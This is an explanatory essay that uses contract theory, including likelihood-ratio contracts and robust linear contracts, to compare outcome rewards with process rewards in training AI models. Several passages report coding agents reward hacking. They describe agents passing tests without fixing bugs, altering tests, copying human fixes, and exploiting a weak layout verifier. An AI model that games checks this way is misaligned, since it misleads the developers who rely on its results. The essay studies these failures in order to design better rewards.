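# Paying for outcomes versus paying for signals of effort in AI reward design

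## Hidden effort and what a reward can be tied to

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how one party can use payments to influence another's actions. In its central model, a principal sets the reward and benefits from the work, and an agent puts in the time and effort. Examples of principal and agent are a manager and an employee, a client and a lawyer, and a patient and a doctor. The principal usually cannot see what the agent does. A client sees the verdict but not the hours of preparation, and a verdict can go against a diligent lawyer or in favour of a lazy one. Economists call the agent's unseen choice a hidden action and the resulting incentive problem moral hazard.

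Developers of AI systems face a similar difficulty when they train a language model with rewards. They can often check whether an answer is correct, but it is much harder to check whether the model reached it legitimately. They must therefore decide whether to base the reward on the result or on some evidence of how the model got there.

Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traced the economic problem to the fact that two parties cannot base a contract on an action that only one of them observes. If the principal could see the action, she could penalize every choice but the right one, and the problem would disappear. Usually she cannot, or monitoring would cost too much, so she has to rely on imperfect evidence. One of Holmstrom's examples is a machine repairman whose effort determines how long, on average, the machine will run before it breaks down again. The owner observes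 the running time, which is imperfect evidence of his effort because a careful repair may still fail early and a careless one may last for months.

### The hidden-action model

The model has a compact form, which Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, set out as follows. The agent picks one of several actions. Action i costs him cᵢ and leads to result j with probability qᵢⱼ. Result j is worth rⱼ to the principal, who sees the result but not the action. A contract is a rule that fixes a payment tⱼ for each result she may observe. For each action one can then work out two averages:

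- the expected value to the principal, Rᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ rⱼ
- the expected payment to the agent, Tᵢ = Σⱼ qᵢⱼ tⱼ

The agent chooses the action with the largest expected payment minus cost, Tᵢ − cᵢ, and the principal keeps Rᵢ − Tᵢ. The two shares add up to Rᵢ − cᵢ, which doesn't depend on the payment for a given action. The contract thus divides the gains from the work between the parties, but it also affects their size because it changes which action the agent prefers.

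In an example from the same survey, the possible results are worth 0, 1 and 7. Doing nothing costs the agent nothing and produces 0. Moderate effort costs him 1 and produces 1 or 7 with equal probability. Full effort costs him 2 and produces 7 five times out of six, and 1 otherwise. Suppose the principal offers a payment of 1 for the result worth 1 and a payment of 3 for the result worth 7. Moderate effort then earns the agent 2 on average, or 1 after his cost. Full effort earns him 8/3 on average, or only 2/3 after his cost, so he chooses moderate effort. Full effort would raise the average value of the work from 4 to 6 for an extra cost of 1, but under this contract it raises his expected pay by only 2/3. The principal's task is to find better payments, and economists call the contract that leaves her with the most the optimal contract.

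Two assumptions in this model need explanation. One is that payments cannot be negative, which economists call limited liability. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) points out that without this assumption the problem often has a trivial solution. If the agent cares only about his average payoff, the principal can sell him the whole project for slightly less than the most it can be expected to yield after costs. The agent then owns everything he produces and will choose the best action for his own sake. Limited liability rules out this solution. Holmstrom ruled it out differently, by assuming a risk-averse agent, who would demand extra pay for bearing the project's risk. Limited liability also makes incentives expensive, because the principal cannot take money back after a failure and so may have to pay more on success than the effort itself costs.

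The other assumption in the standard model is that the principal knows every action open to the agent, how much effort each one takes, and how likely each one is to lead to each result. She cannot watch him, but she can predict exactly how he will respond to any contract she offers. This is a strong assumption, and much of the disagreement over how to pay agents is about what happens when it fails.

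### Value, measurement and evidence

So far the principal has paid for results as if she could observe exactly what she wants. In practice, a payment can depend on three different things. Realized value is what the work is worth to the principal. The measured outcome is the recorded result, such as a sales figure or a test score, which may differ from realized value. A signal of effort is any observation whose probability depends on what the agent did, whether or not the observation is worth anything in itself.

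A retail bank wants its branches to build profitable relationships with customers. That profit is the realized value, but it arrives slowly, and part of it takes the form of reputation, which is hard to quantify. The number of accounts a branch opens is a measured outcome, available at the end of each day. A record of meetings with customers would be a signal of effort, since the meetings earn nothing by themselves but a diligent branch will hold more of them. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), describes how Wells Fargo gave its branch managers strong incentives to sell more products to each customer. As the sales goals tightened, some managers raised the measured outcome by opening accounts without the customers' knowledge. The empty accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million, but the realized value fell because the bank paid $185 million in penalties and,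 in Holmström's judgment, lost far more through the damage to its reputation.

A measured outcome can also be a signal of effort. A high sales figure is both, since hard-working salespeople tend to sell more. Holmstrom pointed out in 1979 that a contract can use the result of the work as evidence about the agent's action, even when the principal cares about the result for its own sake. A principal can therefore base pay on the same observation in two ways. She can pay the agent a share of the work's realized value, as a linear contract does with a fixed fraction. Or she can set each payment according to how strongly the observation suggests that the agent did what she wanted. A very valuable result may then earn the agent little if a lazy agent would have been just as likely to produce it.

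The principal can also combine several observations. *The Performance Pay Nobel* (2016), a post about this work on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, describes a wage with a fixed part, a bonus that depends on output and another that depends on a separate signal of effort, such as a supervisor's evaluation. The separate signal is useful because output depends partly on luck, so a principal who pays on output alone will often punish hard-working agents in bad times and reward lazy ones in good times. Part of the blog's argument assumes that the agent dislikes risk. But even an agent who doesn't mind risk has little reason to work hard when luck largely decides the result, because his effort changes his pay only a little.

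In a second case, a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to fix a bug. The realized value is working software that other people can maintain. The measured outcome is whether the program passes a set of automated tests. A signal of effort might be a session log showing that the agent reproduced the bug, read the relevant code and checked its change before finishing.

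METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examines the gap between passing tests and being useful software. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, review 296 changes that AI agents had written for three open-source projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses automated tests to grade attempts to resolve real software issues. Even after an adjustment for noise in their decisions, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy, but others broke code elsewhere or did not solve the reported problem.

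This evidence is limited because the agents had a single attempt and no feedback, unlike human developers, and the newest model in the sample dates from late 2025. METR also did not set out to study cheating, and an agent can fall short of a maintainer's standards without exploiting anything. The study does establish a gap between the measure and the realized value for these agents on this benchmark. It also shows that realized value is hard to observe even with experts on hand. When METR gave the same maintainers human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before, they approved only 68% of them. A maintainer's verdict is still a measurement, though probably one closer to realized value than a test result is.

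### Rewards in reinforcement learning

Developers train many AI models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a reward function scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The developer needs to specify how to score an attempt, but not how to do the task.

An outcome reward is a score computed from the final result alone, such as a correct answer to a mathematics problem or a program that passes its tests. The verifier is the program or model that decides whether the result counts as correct. A process reward is computed from how the model reached the result. Many current models write out reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and a process reward may score each step. Training produces more reasoning than people can read, so developers may train a second model, called a process reward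 model, to score the steps.

An outcome reward can score the answer accurately and still contain no information about the reasoning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) shows this in a setting where written rules, turned into a program, determine both the right decision and the right grounds for it. A verifier that checked only the decision could not tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, and it chose wrongly 50.4% of the time, about the same as chance. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) similarly notes that software tests can show a change to a program passes, but not that the agent produced it through legitimate work. The agent may have copied the original human fix from the project's records or altered the tests.

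Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting the evaluation instead of doing the intended task. It doesn't require altering the tests. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which presents a benchmark for coding agents, describes a verifier for programs that compute web page layouts. One layout setting has the same value for most elements on a page, so a program that always printed that value would usually be right. If the verifier gave credit for each correct setting separately, such a program would earn a good part of the reward without computing any layout. The designers therefore gave credit for an element only when all of its layout values were correct.

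Other gaps of this kind may remain after one is closed. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 recorded attempts from the data used to train one coding model. In 19.4% of them, the agent's change passed the tests but behaved differently from the accepted fix in a situation that the bug report described. This percentage comes from a single dataset. Some of these changes may be honest mistakes, but a reward that depends only on the tests will reinforce those as much as deliberate exploits.

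In the language of contract theory, the developer is the principal, the model is the agent, and the reward function is the contract. An outcome reward depends on a measured outcome, and a process reward depends on a signal of effort, or at least on something the developer hopes is one. AI services are also sold under ordinary commercial contracts. Dütting and colleagues note that customers mostly pay for language models by subscription or by the token, a small unit of text, and suggest that a brand might instead pay a marketing agent according to profit or audience engagement. In training, however, the scores change the model itself. No money changes hands, and the model does not read an offer and decide how to respond. It is therefore an open question whether results about commercial contracts apply to training.

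### A running example

This example is invented, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. A principal hires an agent for a software project. Success is worth 10 to her and failure is worth 0. The agent can work or shirk. She cannot see which, but she can see whether the project succeeded and whether a log of the agent's activity is clean. A clean log has no value of its own.

| Agent's action | Cost to the agent | Probability of success | Probability of a clean log |
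|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Shirk | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The log and the project's success are independent given the agent's action, so among agents who work, those with a clean log succeed as often as those without one. An agent who works produces both a success and a clean log with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, while an agent who shirks does so with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. Both parties care only about their average payoffs, and payments cannot be negative. For now, the principal also observes success without error, so the measured outcome equals the realized value.

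Work is worth having because it raises the expected value of the project from 2 to 6 and costs the agent only 1. A fixed wage will not secure it, because the agent would receive the same wage for shirking and save himself the cost. The payment has to vary with something the principal can see, which here means either success or the log. She wants success, but an agent who works still fails four times in ten, and one who shirks succeeds twice in ten. The log is worthless to her, but it distinguishes work from shirking much more reliably.

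She knows everything in the table, but a real principal may not. The agent might have a third option she never thought to list, perhaps an easy way to produce a clean log without doing the work. Is she better off paying for outcomes or for signals of effort, and does the answer change when the agent can do things she has not foreseen?

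## Paying for evidence of effort

If the agent in the running example has only the two options in the table, the principal can calculate the cheapest way to get him to work. She should pay only when she sees the observation that best distinguishes working from shirking, regardless of what that observation is worth to her.

### Two actions and a risk-neutral agent

Let pⱼ be the probability of observation j if the agent works and qⱼ its probability if he shirks. Working costs him c, and the principal pays him tⱼ when she sees observation j. She wants to minimize her expected payment, Σⱼ pⱼtⱼ, on condition that he does at least as well by working as by shirking:

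Σⱼ pⱼtⱼ − c ≥ Σⱼ qⱼtⱼ, or equivalently Σⱼ (pⱼ − qⱼ)tⱼ ≥ c

The left side of the second inequality is the extra pay the agent can expect from working, which has to cover his effort. Payments also cannot be negative. By convention, an agent who is indifferent does what the principal wants.

A payment tⱼ adds pⱼtⱼ to the principal's expected bill and (pⱼ − qⱼ)tⱼ to the agent's incentive. So each unit of expected spending on observation j buys this much incentive:

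(pⱼ − qⱼ)/pⱼ = 1 − 1/Lⱼ, where Lⱼ = pⱼ/qⱼ

Lⱼ is the likelihood ratio. The higher it is, the more incentive she gets for her money, so the cheapest contract pays only for the observation with the highest ratio, L. Its expected cost is c/(1 − 1/L). If a shirking agent could never produce that observation, L would be infinite and she would pay exactly c, as if she could see him work. Otherwise she pays more than c, and the agent keeps the difference.

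The running example has four possible observations:

| Observation | Probability if he works | Probability if he shirks | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean log, success | 0.54 | 0.02 | 27 |
| Clean log, failure | 0.36 | 0.08 | 4.5 |
| Unclean log, success | 0.06 | 0.18 | 1/3 |
| Unclean log, failure | 0.04 | 0.72 | 1/18 |

The best contract pays only when the log is clean and the project succeeds. The payment must be 1/(0.54 − 0.02), or about 1.92. The principal pays 1.04 on average and keeps 4.96 of the project's expected value of 6.

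A bonus for a clean log alone does almost as well. An agent who works is nine times as likely to produce a clean log as one who doesn't, so a bonus of 1.25 is enough. It costs her 1.125 on average and leaves her 4.875. She could instead give the agent a share of the project's value. Working raises that value by 4 on average, so the smallest share that makes working worthwhile for him is one quarter. He then receives 2.5 for each success, which costs her 1.5 on average and leaves her 4.5. The share is more expensive because an agent who works is only three times as likely to succeed as one who doesn't.

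A success with an unclean log is worth 10 to the principal, but the best contract pays nothing for it because it is more likely to come from an agent who shirked.

### Several actions

An agent usually has more than two options, and a payment that deters one of them may make another more attractive. The economists Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart showed in 1983 how to handle this by taking the actions one at a time. In the version that Dütting and colleagues give, the principal picks an action i and looks for the cheapest payments that make the agent prefer it:

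- minimize Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ
- subject to Σⱼ qᵢⱼtⱼ − cᵢ ≥ Σⱼ qₖⱼtⱼ − cₖ for every other action k, and tⱼ ≥ 0

The principal can find the minimum payment that will make the agent choose a given action by solving a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. She solves one for each action, subtracts the minimum payment from the action's expected value, and chooses the action that leaves her with the most. No contract based on results can make the agent choose an action if he can produce exactly the same pattern of results at a lower average cost by randomizing among other actions.

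In the earlier example with results worth 0, 1 and 7, payments of 1 and 3 for the two better results led the agent to choose moderate effort and left the principal 2. The solution to the linear program for full effort is to pay 3 for the result worth 7 and nothing for the others. This costs 2.5 on average and leaves her 3.5, while the most she can get with moderate effort is 3. The optimal contract is therefore the earlier one without the payment of 1. That payment discouraged full effort because moderate effort produces the result worth 1 three times as often as full effort does.

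### An agent who dislikes risk

Someone who cares only about average pay would accept a payment of 1.92 that an honest agent misses 46% of the time. Holmstrom (1979) analysed an agent who dislikes risk. He values a payment w at u(w), and each extra unit of money matters less to him the more he already has. He also chooses his effort, a, from a continuous range instead of a list.

The principal again minimizes expected pay, under two constraints. The agent must do at least as well as he could elsewhere, and he must not gain by changing his effort slightly. Let λ be the amount the principal would save if the first constraint were a little looser, and μ the corresponding amount for the second. Write f for the probability density of an observation at the effort she wants, and f_a for the rate at which that density changes as effort rises. Raising the payment for one observation by a unit costs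 her f. It helps with the first constraint by λu′(w)f and with the second by μu′(w)f_a, where u′(w) is the value to the agent of one more unit of money. At the optimum the cost equals the benefit, and dividing by u′(w)f gives Holmstrom's condition:

1/u′(w) = λ + μ f_a/f

The left side rises with the payment w. On the right, only f_a/f varies from one observation to another. It is positive if more effort would make the observation more likely and negative if less likely. It is the continuous counterpart of the likelihood ratio, and with two actions it becomes 1 − 1/L. If μ were zero, the payment would be the same whatever was observed, and the agent would have no reason to make an effort.

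In a variation on the running example, suppose the agent values a payment w at √w, working costs him 1 on that scale, and another job would give him 1. If the principal could see him work, she would pay him a flat 4, since √4 − 1 = 1. If she can see only whether the project succeeded, the cheapest contract that gets him to work pays 9 for success and 0.25 for failure. This contract pays 5.5 on average and leaves her 0.5, so she would do better to pay a flat wage of 1 and let him shirk, which leaves her 1.

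If she can also see the log, she pays about 4.31 for a clean log with a success and 4.25 for a clean log with a failure. She pays 3.39 for an unclean log with a success and 0.41 for an unclean log with a failure. Her average payment falls to 4.08, which makes it worth having him work after all. Pay is nearly the same for most of the results an honest agent is likely to produce, and it drops sharply only when there is strong evidence of shirking.

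### The informativeness principle

The log in this variation has no value of its own, but it makes the work affordable. The general result is the informativeness principle. An additional signal lowers the cost of inducing effort if it changes f_a/f, which means it adds information about the agent's action beyond what the principal could already infer. If f_a/f is the same for every value of the signal, the signal is useless to her. In the slides for his Nobel lecture, Holmström added that a contract should leave out uninformative signals. They would expose the agent to risk without improving his incentives, and he would want compensation for that risk.

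A signal can be useful even if the agent has no influence over it. The price of oil alone is not evidence of how well an oil company is managed, but it helps the owners interpret the company's profits. High profits are weaker evidence of good management when oil is expensive, because high prices raise profits across the industry. A contract that adjusts for the oil price can remove some of this luck from the manager's pay. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* points out that actual bonuses for chief executives often make no such adjustment.

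In *The Value of Performance Signals Under Contracting Constraints*, Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2017) follow Holmstrom in comparing the principal's problem under this principle to a hypothesis test of whether the agent worked. They also note that the comparison is odd, because she designed the contract so that the agent would work, and if her model is right, he did. When the project fails, she withholds his pay even though she already knows that he is not to blame.

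The payments are meant to influence a choice the agent makes before the principal observes anything. If he expected her to forgive failures afterwards, he would lose nothing by shirking, so he would shirk. She therefore has to commit to treating the evidence as if she doubted whether he had worked. The likelihood ratio measures how much worse an agent would have done under the contract if he had shirked.

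### When a better result earns less

When pay is based on evidence of effort, a more valuable result can earn less. Suppose a salesperson can bring in nothing, an ordinary order worth 5 or a huge order worth 10. Huge orders arrive with probability 0.2 whether or not he works. He gets an ordinary order with probability 0.7 if he works and 0.1 if he shirks, and working is as bad for him as losing 1 in pay. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if he works divided by its probability if he shirks, is 7 for an ordinary order and 1 for a huge one. The cheapest contract that gets him to work therefore pays 1.67 for an ordinary order and nothing for a huge one.

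A salesperson on that contract who lands a huge order would want to make it look ordinary. Dütting and colleagues make the same point about a salesperson who hides or cancels orders. They also give an example where the causes are less obvious, with four actions and six results worth between 1 and 5.2. The optimal contract pays 3.93 for a result worth 5, 2.04 for one worth 5.1, and nothing for one worth 5.2. Only the agent's most expensive action can produce the 5.2 result. That action costs him 0.2 more than the next most expensive one but adds only 0.1 to the expected value of the work. The principal doesn't want him to take it, so she pays nothing for the result that shows he did.

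The highest payment goes to the best result if the agent has only two possible actions and more valuable results are always stronger evidence of work. Economists call the second condition the monotone likelihood ratio property, and many models assume it.

### Where the principle fails

Holmstrom's derivation compares the desired effort only with slightly different levels of effort, which economists call the first-order approach. This is risky because the agent may be tempted to do something very different. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2019), in *The Informativeness Principle Without the First-Order Approach*, give the example of an academic who is deciding whether to work from home for the day, rather than whether to leave the office one minute earlier.

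They also describe an agent who can invest in a sound project, shirk, or spend the firm's money on a fanciful project that interests him. A record of his hours in the office is evidence about shirking. If the fanciful project tempts him instead, the record is useless, because he will be in the office either way. A signal is valuable only if it bears on the temptation the contract has to overcome. An audit showing whether he invested in the sound project would be evidence about both alternatives.

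Even a signal that bears on every alternative can have no value. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb (2014), in *The Generalized Informativeness Principle*, construct a case with one costly action, which the principal wants, and two free ones. The principal sees high or low output and a signal that takes one of two values. If the agent takes the costly action, all four combinations are equally likely. Under one free action, high output comes with the first value of the signal with probability 1/4 and with the second with probability 1/8. Under the other free action, these two probabilities are reversed. If the principal pays more for high output with the second value, she makes the first free action less attractive and the second more attractive by the same amount, so she gains nothing by using the signal. This result requires an exact balance that almost any small change in the numbers would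 upset. They prove that, apart from such coincidences, a signal that bears on every alternative does have value.

Limits on pay are a more practical reason to ignore information. Chaigneau and colleagues (2017) study a risk-neutral manager whose pay cannot fall below zero or rise above a cap. The optimal contract pays the maximum when the likelihood ratio is above a threshold and nothing when it is below. A signal that strengthens evidence already above the threshold, or weakens evidence below it, changes no payment. In the running example, suppose the principal could commission a report on every failed project. The contract pays nothing after a failure, even one with a clean log, which has a ratio of 4.5. The report would change the contract only if it could raise that ratio above 27, which requires a finding more than six times as likely from an agent who worked than from one who did not.

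### Errors in the probabilities

All these contracts depend on the principal's estimates. Her payment of 1.92 makes the agent exactly indifferent between working and shirking. Suppose an agent who works produces a clean log 88% of the time instead of 90%. Working then raises his expected pay by 0.98, which is less than his cost of 1, so he shirks and she keeps 1.96 instead of 4.96.

She can protect herself against an error of this size by paying 2. That would still make him work, and it would cost her only 1.08 on average if her original estimate was right. A profit share set at exactly one quarter would need a similar margin. Contracts that concentrate pay on the strongest evidence have a further weakness, because the strongest evidence is often rare. Suppose one working agent in a thousand produces some observation that a shirking agent never does. In theory the principal can pay 1,000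 for it and nothing otherwise, at an average cost of exactly 1. But a payment of 1,000 is a hundred times the value of the whole project. She would also have to estimate the probability of 0.001 accurately, because the agent shirks if the true figure is 0.0009. The 2017 paper assumes a cap on pay partly because, without one, the optimal contract typically involves very large payments of this kind.

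Small estimation errors can change which observations the contract pays for, as well as how much it pays. If two observations have almost the same likelihood ratio, a slight revision of the estimates can move all the pay from one to the other. Dütting and colleagues give this sensitivity as one reason for studying simpler contracts.

### Contracts for text from language models

The probabilities are easier to estimate when the agent is a company that runs language models for customers. A customer who pays by the token cannot see which model produced the text, so the company can save money by using a cheaper one. The choice of model is the hidden action. *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen, 2024) proposes paying according to an automated score of each response. The customer uses records of how often each model has earned each score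 to set payments that make the best model the most profitable one to run.

The resulting contract is a statistical test multiplied by a sum of money. The test looks at the score and decides whether the best model produced it. It can go wrong by passing work from a cheaper model, a false positive, or by failing work from the best one, a false negative. The customer may not know the company's costs, so let b be an upper limit on how much more the best model costs than the cheapest. The paper proves that the lowest expected payment that always works is

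b/(1 − FP/TP)

FP is the probability that a cheaper model passes the test, and TP is the probability that the best model passes. If there are several cheaper models, the test has to work against whichever is hardest to tell from the best. If there is only one, TP/FP is the likelihood ratio of passing, and the formula is the same as in the two-action problem. In the running example it gives 1/(1 − 0.02/0.54), or 1.04.

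A customer may care more about the largest payment she could have to make. The paper calls this the budget and shows that its minimum is b/(1 − FP − FN), where FN is the probability of a false negative. The best test for minimizing the budget passes everything that is more likely to come from the better model. In the running example, that means paying for any clean log. The false positive and false negative rates are both 0.1, so the budget is 1/0.8, or 1.25. This simple log bonus was slightly more expensive on average, but it has the smallest possible maximum payment.

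Saig and colleagues calculated contracts for a customer who wants the largest version of the Llama 2 and CodeLlama models, which come in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. On two sets of programming problems, the contract pays only for code that passes its tests. Allowing for uncertainty about costs raised the payment by about 15% on both sets. The easier set needed higher payments because the three models' pass rates were closer together. Contracts cost more when the models are harder to tell apart, and the difficulty of the task matters only because it affects this.

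For conversation, they used GPT-4's scores, from 1 to 10, for responses to 80 prompts, and considered only contracts in which a higher score never earns less. The contract with the lowest average cost paid only for the highest-quality responses. It averaged $4.82 per million tokens but could pay as much as $12.20. The contract with the lowest maximum payment averaged $5.48 and paid at most $6.63. It paid nothing for poor scores, a base rate for middling ones and extra for the best. The dollar figures are rough estimates from electricity use, and they acknowledge that benchmark prompts are much less varied than real ones. They calculated how a profit-maximizing company would respond but did not test the contracts on a real company.

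Good evaluation also costs money. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz et al., 2026) lets the customer look at a cheap signal before deciding whether to pay for a better one. In its main example, the cheap signal is whether a response is longer than 250 characters, and the expensive one is a human comparison with a reference answer. GPT-4o mini tends to write longer responses than the more expensive GPT-4o, so a short response is mild evidence that it came from the better model. Under the optimal contract, the customer pays $0.03 for a long response without checking it. She sends a short response for comparison and pays $0.47 if it wins. Assuming a winning answer is worth $2 to her, she does 14% better than she would under the best contract that doesn't adapt.

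In theory, the customer can cut her inspection costs further, almost to zero, by inspecting at random. She can halve the chance of inspection and double the payment for passing it, which halves her inspection costs and leaves the company's incentive unchanged. She can repeat this indefinitely, and the contract approaches an enormous payment that the company has almost no chance of receiving. Saig and colleagues rule this out either by assuming that the customer cannot commit in advance to a probability of inspection, or by requiring that a response never earns more after inspection than it would have earned without one.

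Customers can also leave early, and *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) shows that this can defeat the likelihood-ratio contract. When the number of tasks is fixed and each one passes or fails, a perfect record is the strongest evidence of a good model, so the cheapest contract pays only for a perfect record. If the customer leaves after the first failure, the company earns nothing whichever model it runs, so it may as well run the cheap one. Paying for each success fails if the customer leaves after the first success, because the company gets exactly one payment whichever model it runs. The cheap model is then more profitable whenever the models' costs differ by a larger factor than their success rates do. On one coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 cost more than three times as much to run as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but succeeded only 1.22 times as often.

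Under their solution, the customer pays a fixed sum on leaving if the whole record up to then is at least as likely to have come from the promised model as from the cheaper one. They prove that this contract has the smallest budget of any that works for every exit rule the customer might follow. The sum depends on which cheaper model the customer wants to deter, and a contract designed against one model may not deter another, even one that is less accurate and more expensive. In their benchmark data, a contract designed against a single alternative deterred every other Claude model on the leaderboard, but the theory does not guarantee this. The customer also needs enough bargaining power to set the terms.

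*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) replaces the statistical test with a contract that pays the agent a share of the output's measured quality. The agent chooses a model and the number of tokens to use, and the principal sees neither choice. As the share rises, the agent uses more tokens on the cheap model. If the better model also needs a larger share than the cheap one to be worth running at all, a large enough share makes the agent switch to it.

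## Paying a share of realized value

A principal's payment scheme can fail if she overlooks an action the agent can take. Suppose the agent in the running example finds a way to produce a clean log every time, at no cost and without doing any work, so the project always fails. If the principal pays 1.25 for a clean log, she pays it every time and gets nothing in return. If she pays a share of the project's value instead, the trick earns the agent nothing, so he has no reason to use it.

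Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, turned this intuition into a theorem. In his model, the principal knows some of the actions available to the agent, what each costs him, and how likely each result is if he takes it. The agent may have any other actions as well, and she has no idea how probable they are. She judges a contract by its guarantee, which is the lowest expected payoff it could give her across all sets of actions that include the known ones. Both parties care only about expected payoffs, payments and action costs cannot be negative, and the worst possible result is worth 0. The principal observes realized value without error.

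Economists had been looking for such a result for some time. Contracts that pay a fixed percentage are common, but under the standard theory the best contract is usually more complicated. Carroll recalls that Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom suggested in 1987 that linear contracts are popular because they are robust. He adds that they suspected no model built on known probabilities could show this properly.

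### How a share produces a guarantee

Let α be the agent's share of the realized value. The principal can use the actions she knows about to work out U, the amount the agent can be sure of earning after costs.

1. Extra options cannot make the agent worse off, so whatever he chooses, he expects at least U after costs.
2. Costs are never negative, so his expected payment is at least U.
3. His payment is α times the value of the work, so the expected value is at least U/α.
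4. The principal keeps the remaining 1 − α, so she receives at least (1 − α)U/α on average.

She cannot count on more than this, because the agent might have a free action worth just over U/α, and he would choose it.

In the running example, working is worth 6 on average and costs the agent 1, while shirking is worth 2 and costs nothing. With a share of one quarter, the agent earns 0.5 either way, so the guarantee is 0.75 × 0.5/0.25, or 1.5. A larger share does better. An agent who works earns 6α − 1, which makes the guarantee

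(1 − α)(6α − 1)/α = 7 − 6α − 1/α

The guarantee is largest, at about 2.10, when the share α is √(1/6), or about 0.41. In general, for a known action with expected value R and a lower cost c, the best share is √(c/R) and the guarantee is (√R − √c)². The principal calculates this guarantee for each action she knows and uses the share for the action with the highest one.

The table compares this share with the contracts from the previous section.

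| Contract | Principal's payoff if the agent can only work or shirk | Guarantee if he may have other actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.92 for a clean log with a success | 4.96 | 0.16 |
| 1.25 for a clean log | 4.875 | −1.25 |
| One quarter of the value | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.41 of the value | 3.55 | 2.10 |
| Nothing | 2 | 2 |

If the principal raises the share from 0.25 to 0.41, she gains 0.60 in the worst case but loses 0.95 if her list was complete. Her guarantee is also only 0.10 higher than if she paid nothing, because an unpaid agent can still shirk, which is worth 2 to her on average. A principal who cares only about the worst case therefore gets almost no benefit from incentives in this example. If the agent's disutility of work were 0.5 instead of 1, her best guarantee would rise to 3.04.

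### Why no other contract guarantees more

Carroll proved that no other contract, however complicated, has a higher guarantee, provided that the principal doesn't choose her contract at random. The running example is too simple to show why, because it has only two levels of value, so any payment based on success alone is a share of the value plus a constant.

In the earlier example with results worth 0, 1 and 7, the optimal contract for known actions pays 3 for the result worth 7 and nothing otherwise. The agent can secure 0.5 under this contract, so his expected payment is at least 0.5. The principal keeps 4 and pays 3 for the best result, and she keeps everything otherwise, so she always keeps at least 4/3 of what she pays. Her expected share is therefore at least 4/3 × 0.5, or about 0.67. She may get barely more than that, because the agent might have a free action that produces 7 slightly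 more than one time in six and 0 otherwise.

If she also pays 3/7 for the result worth 1, she keeps 4/3 of what she pays for every result, so the agent gets a 3/7 share. The ratio behind her guarantee is unchanged, but the agent can now secure 0.71 instead of 0.5, so her guarantee rises to 0.95 even though she pays more for one of the results. The best share in this example is about 0.58, which guarantees her 1.07.

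The general proof follows the same route. Carroll shows that if a contract guarantees more than the principal could get by paying nothing, the guarantee comes from an inequality of this kind:

principal's payoff ≥ κ + λ × agent's payment

The numbers κ and λ depend on the contract, and the inequality holds for every result. The principal can raise each payment until the two sides are equal, which makes the contract a straight line. The agent can then secure at least as much as before, so the guarantee doesn't fall. If the line includes a fixed payment, the principal can remove it and keep the money, because it doesn't affect the agent's choice, and the contract then pays only a share of the value.

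Carroll's explanation of the result is that the principal knows very little about what the agent will do, but does know the lowest payoff he will accept. She can therefore guarantee herself a minimum payoff only by linking her payoff to his, and a linear contract links the two as tightly as possible.

### Signals other than value

In Carroll's basic model, the principal observes only the value of the work, so we can't tell from that model alone whether she should also base pay on a signal like the log, as the informativeness principle recommends.

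*Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to several observations. The principal can see any finite set of results with many features, and v is the value of each result to her. If unforeseen actions can produce any combination of features at any cost from zero upwards, she can replace any contract with one that is linear in v without lowering her guarantee. So she has no use for a signal that doesn't affect v, however informative it is about the actions she knows.

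In the running example, using the log lowers her guarantee. If she pays only for a success with a clean log, her best guarantee is 1.75, compared with 2.10 if she pays for every success. An honest agent sometimes produces an unclean log, so the requirement makes honest work less rewarding, and it would not stop an agent who had found a way to keep the log clean. If she instead keeps the share of 0.41 and adds a bonus of 0.5 for a clean log, her guarantee falls to 1.53, because in the worst case the agent collects the whole bonus and produces less value.

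The conclusion changes if the principal knows that the signal is costly to produce. Carroll's second theorem assumes a lower limit on the cost of every action, including unforeseen ones. This limit can be any convex function of the expected value of the work and the expected values of the signals. Under this assumption, some contract that pays a constant plus a weighted sum of the value and the signals has the highest possible guarantee, so the best contract may pay for the signals as well as the value.

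In the running example, honest work raises the probability of a clean log from 0.1 to 0.9 at a cost of 1, or 0.0125 per percentage point. Suppose the principal knows that no action can raise it at a lower cost per point. She pays 1.25 for a clean log, plus 1% of the project's value. The bonus can then earn the agent at most 0.125 after the cost of producing clean logs. An agent who works gets this 0.125 plus 0.06 from his share, so he will prefer another action only if his share of its value is at least 0.06, which means the action must be worth at least 6. The principal therefore keeps at least 99% of 6 minus 1.25, or 4.69. This is more than twice what she could guarantee with a share alone.

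But if she is wrong and the agent can produce clean logs without effort, she can pay 1.25 under the same contract and get nothing. The worst-case approach therefore conflicts with the informativeness principle when the principal cannot rule out that the agent can produce the signal with little effort. If she can rule this out, both approaches may recommend paying for the signal.

### When the principal knows only averages

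In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues consider a principal who knows every available action, its cost, and the average value it produces, but not the probabilities of its individual results. They show that a linear contract again has the highest worst-case guarantee.

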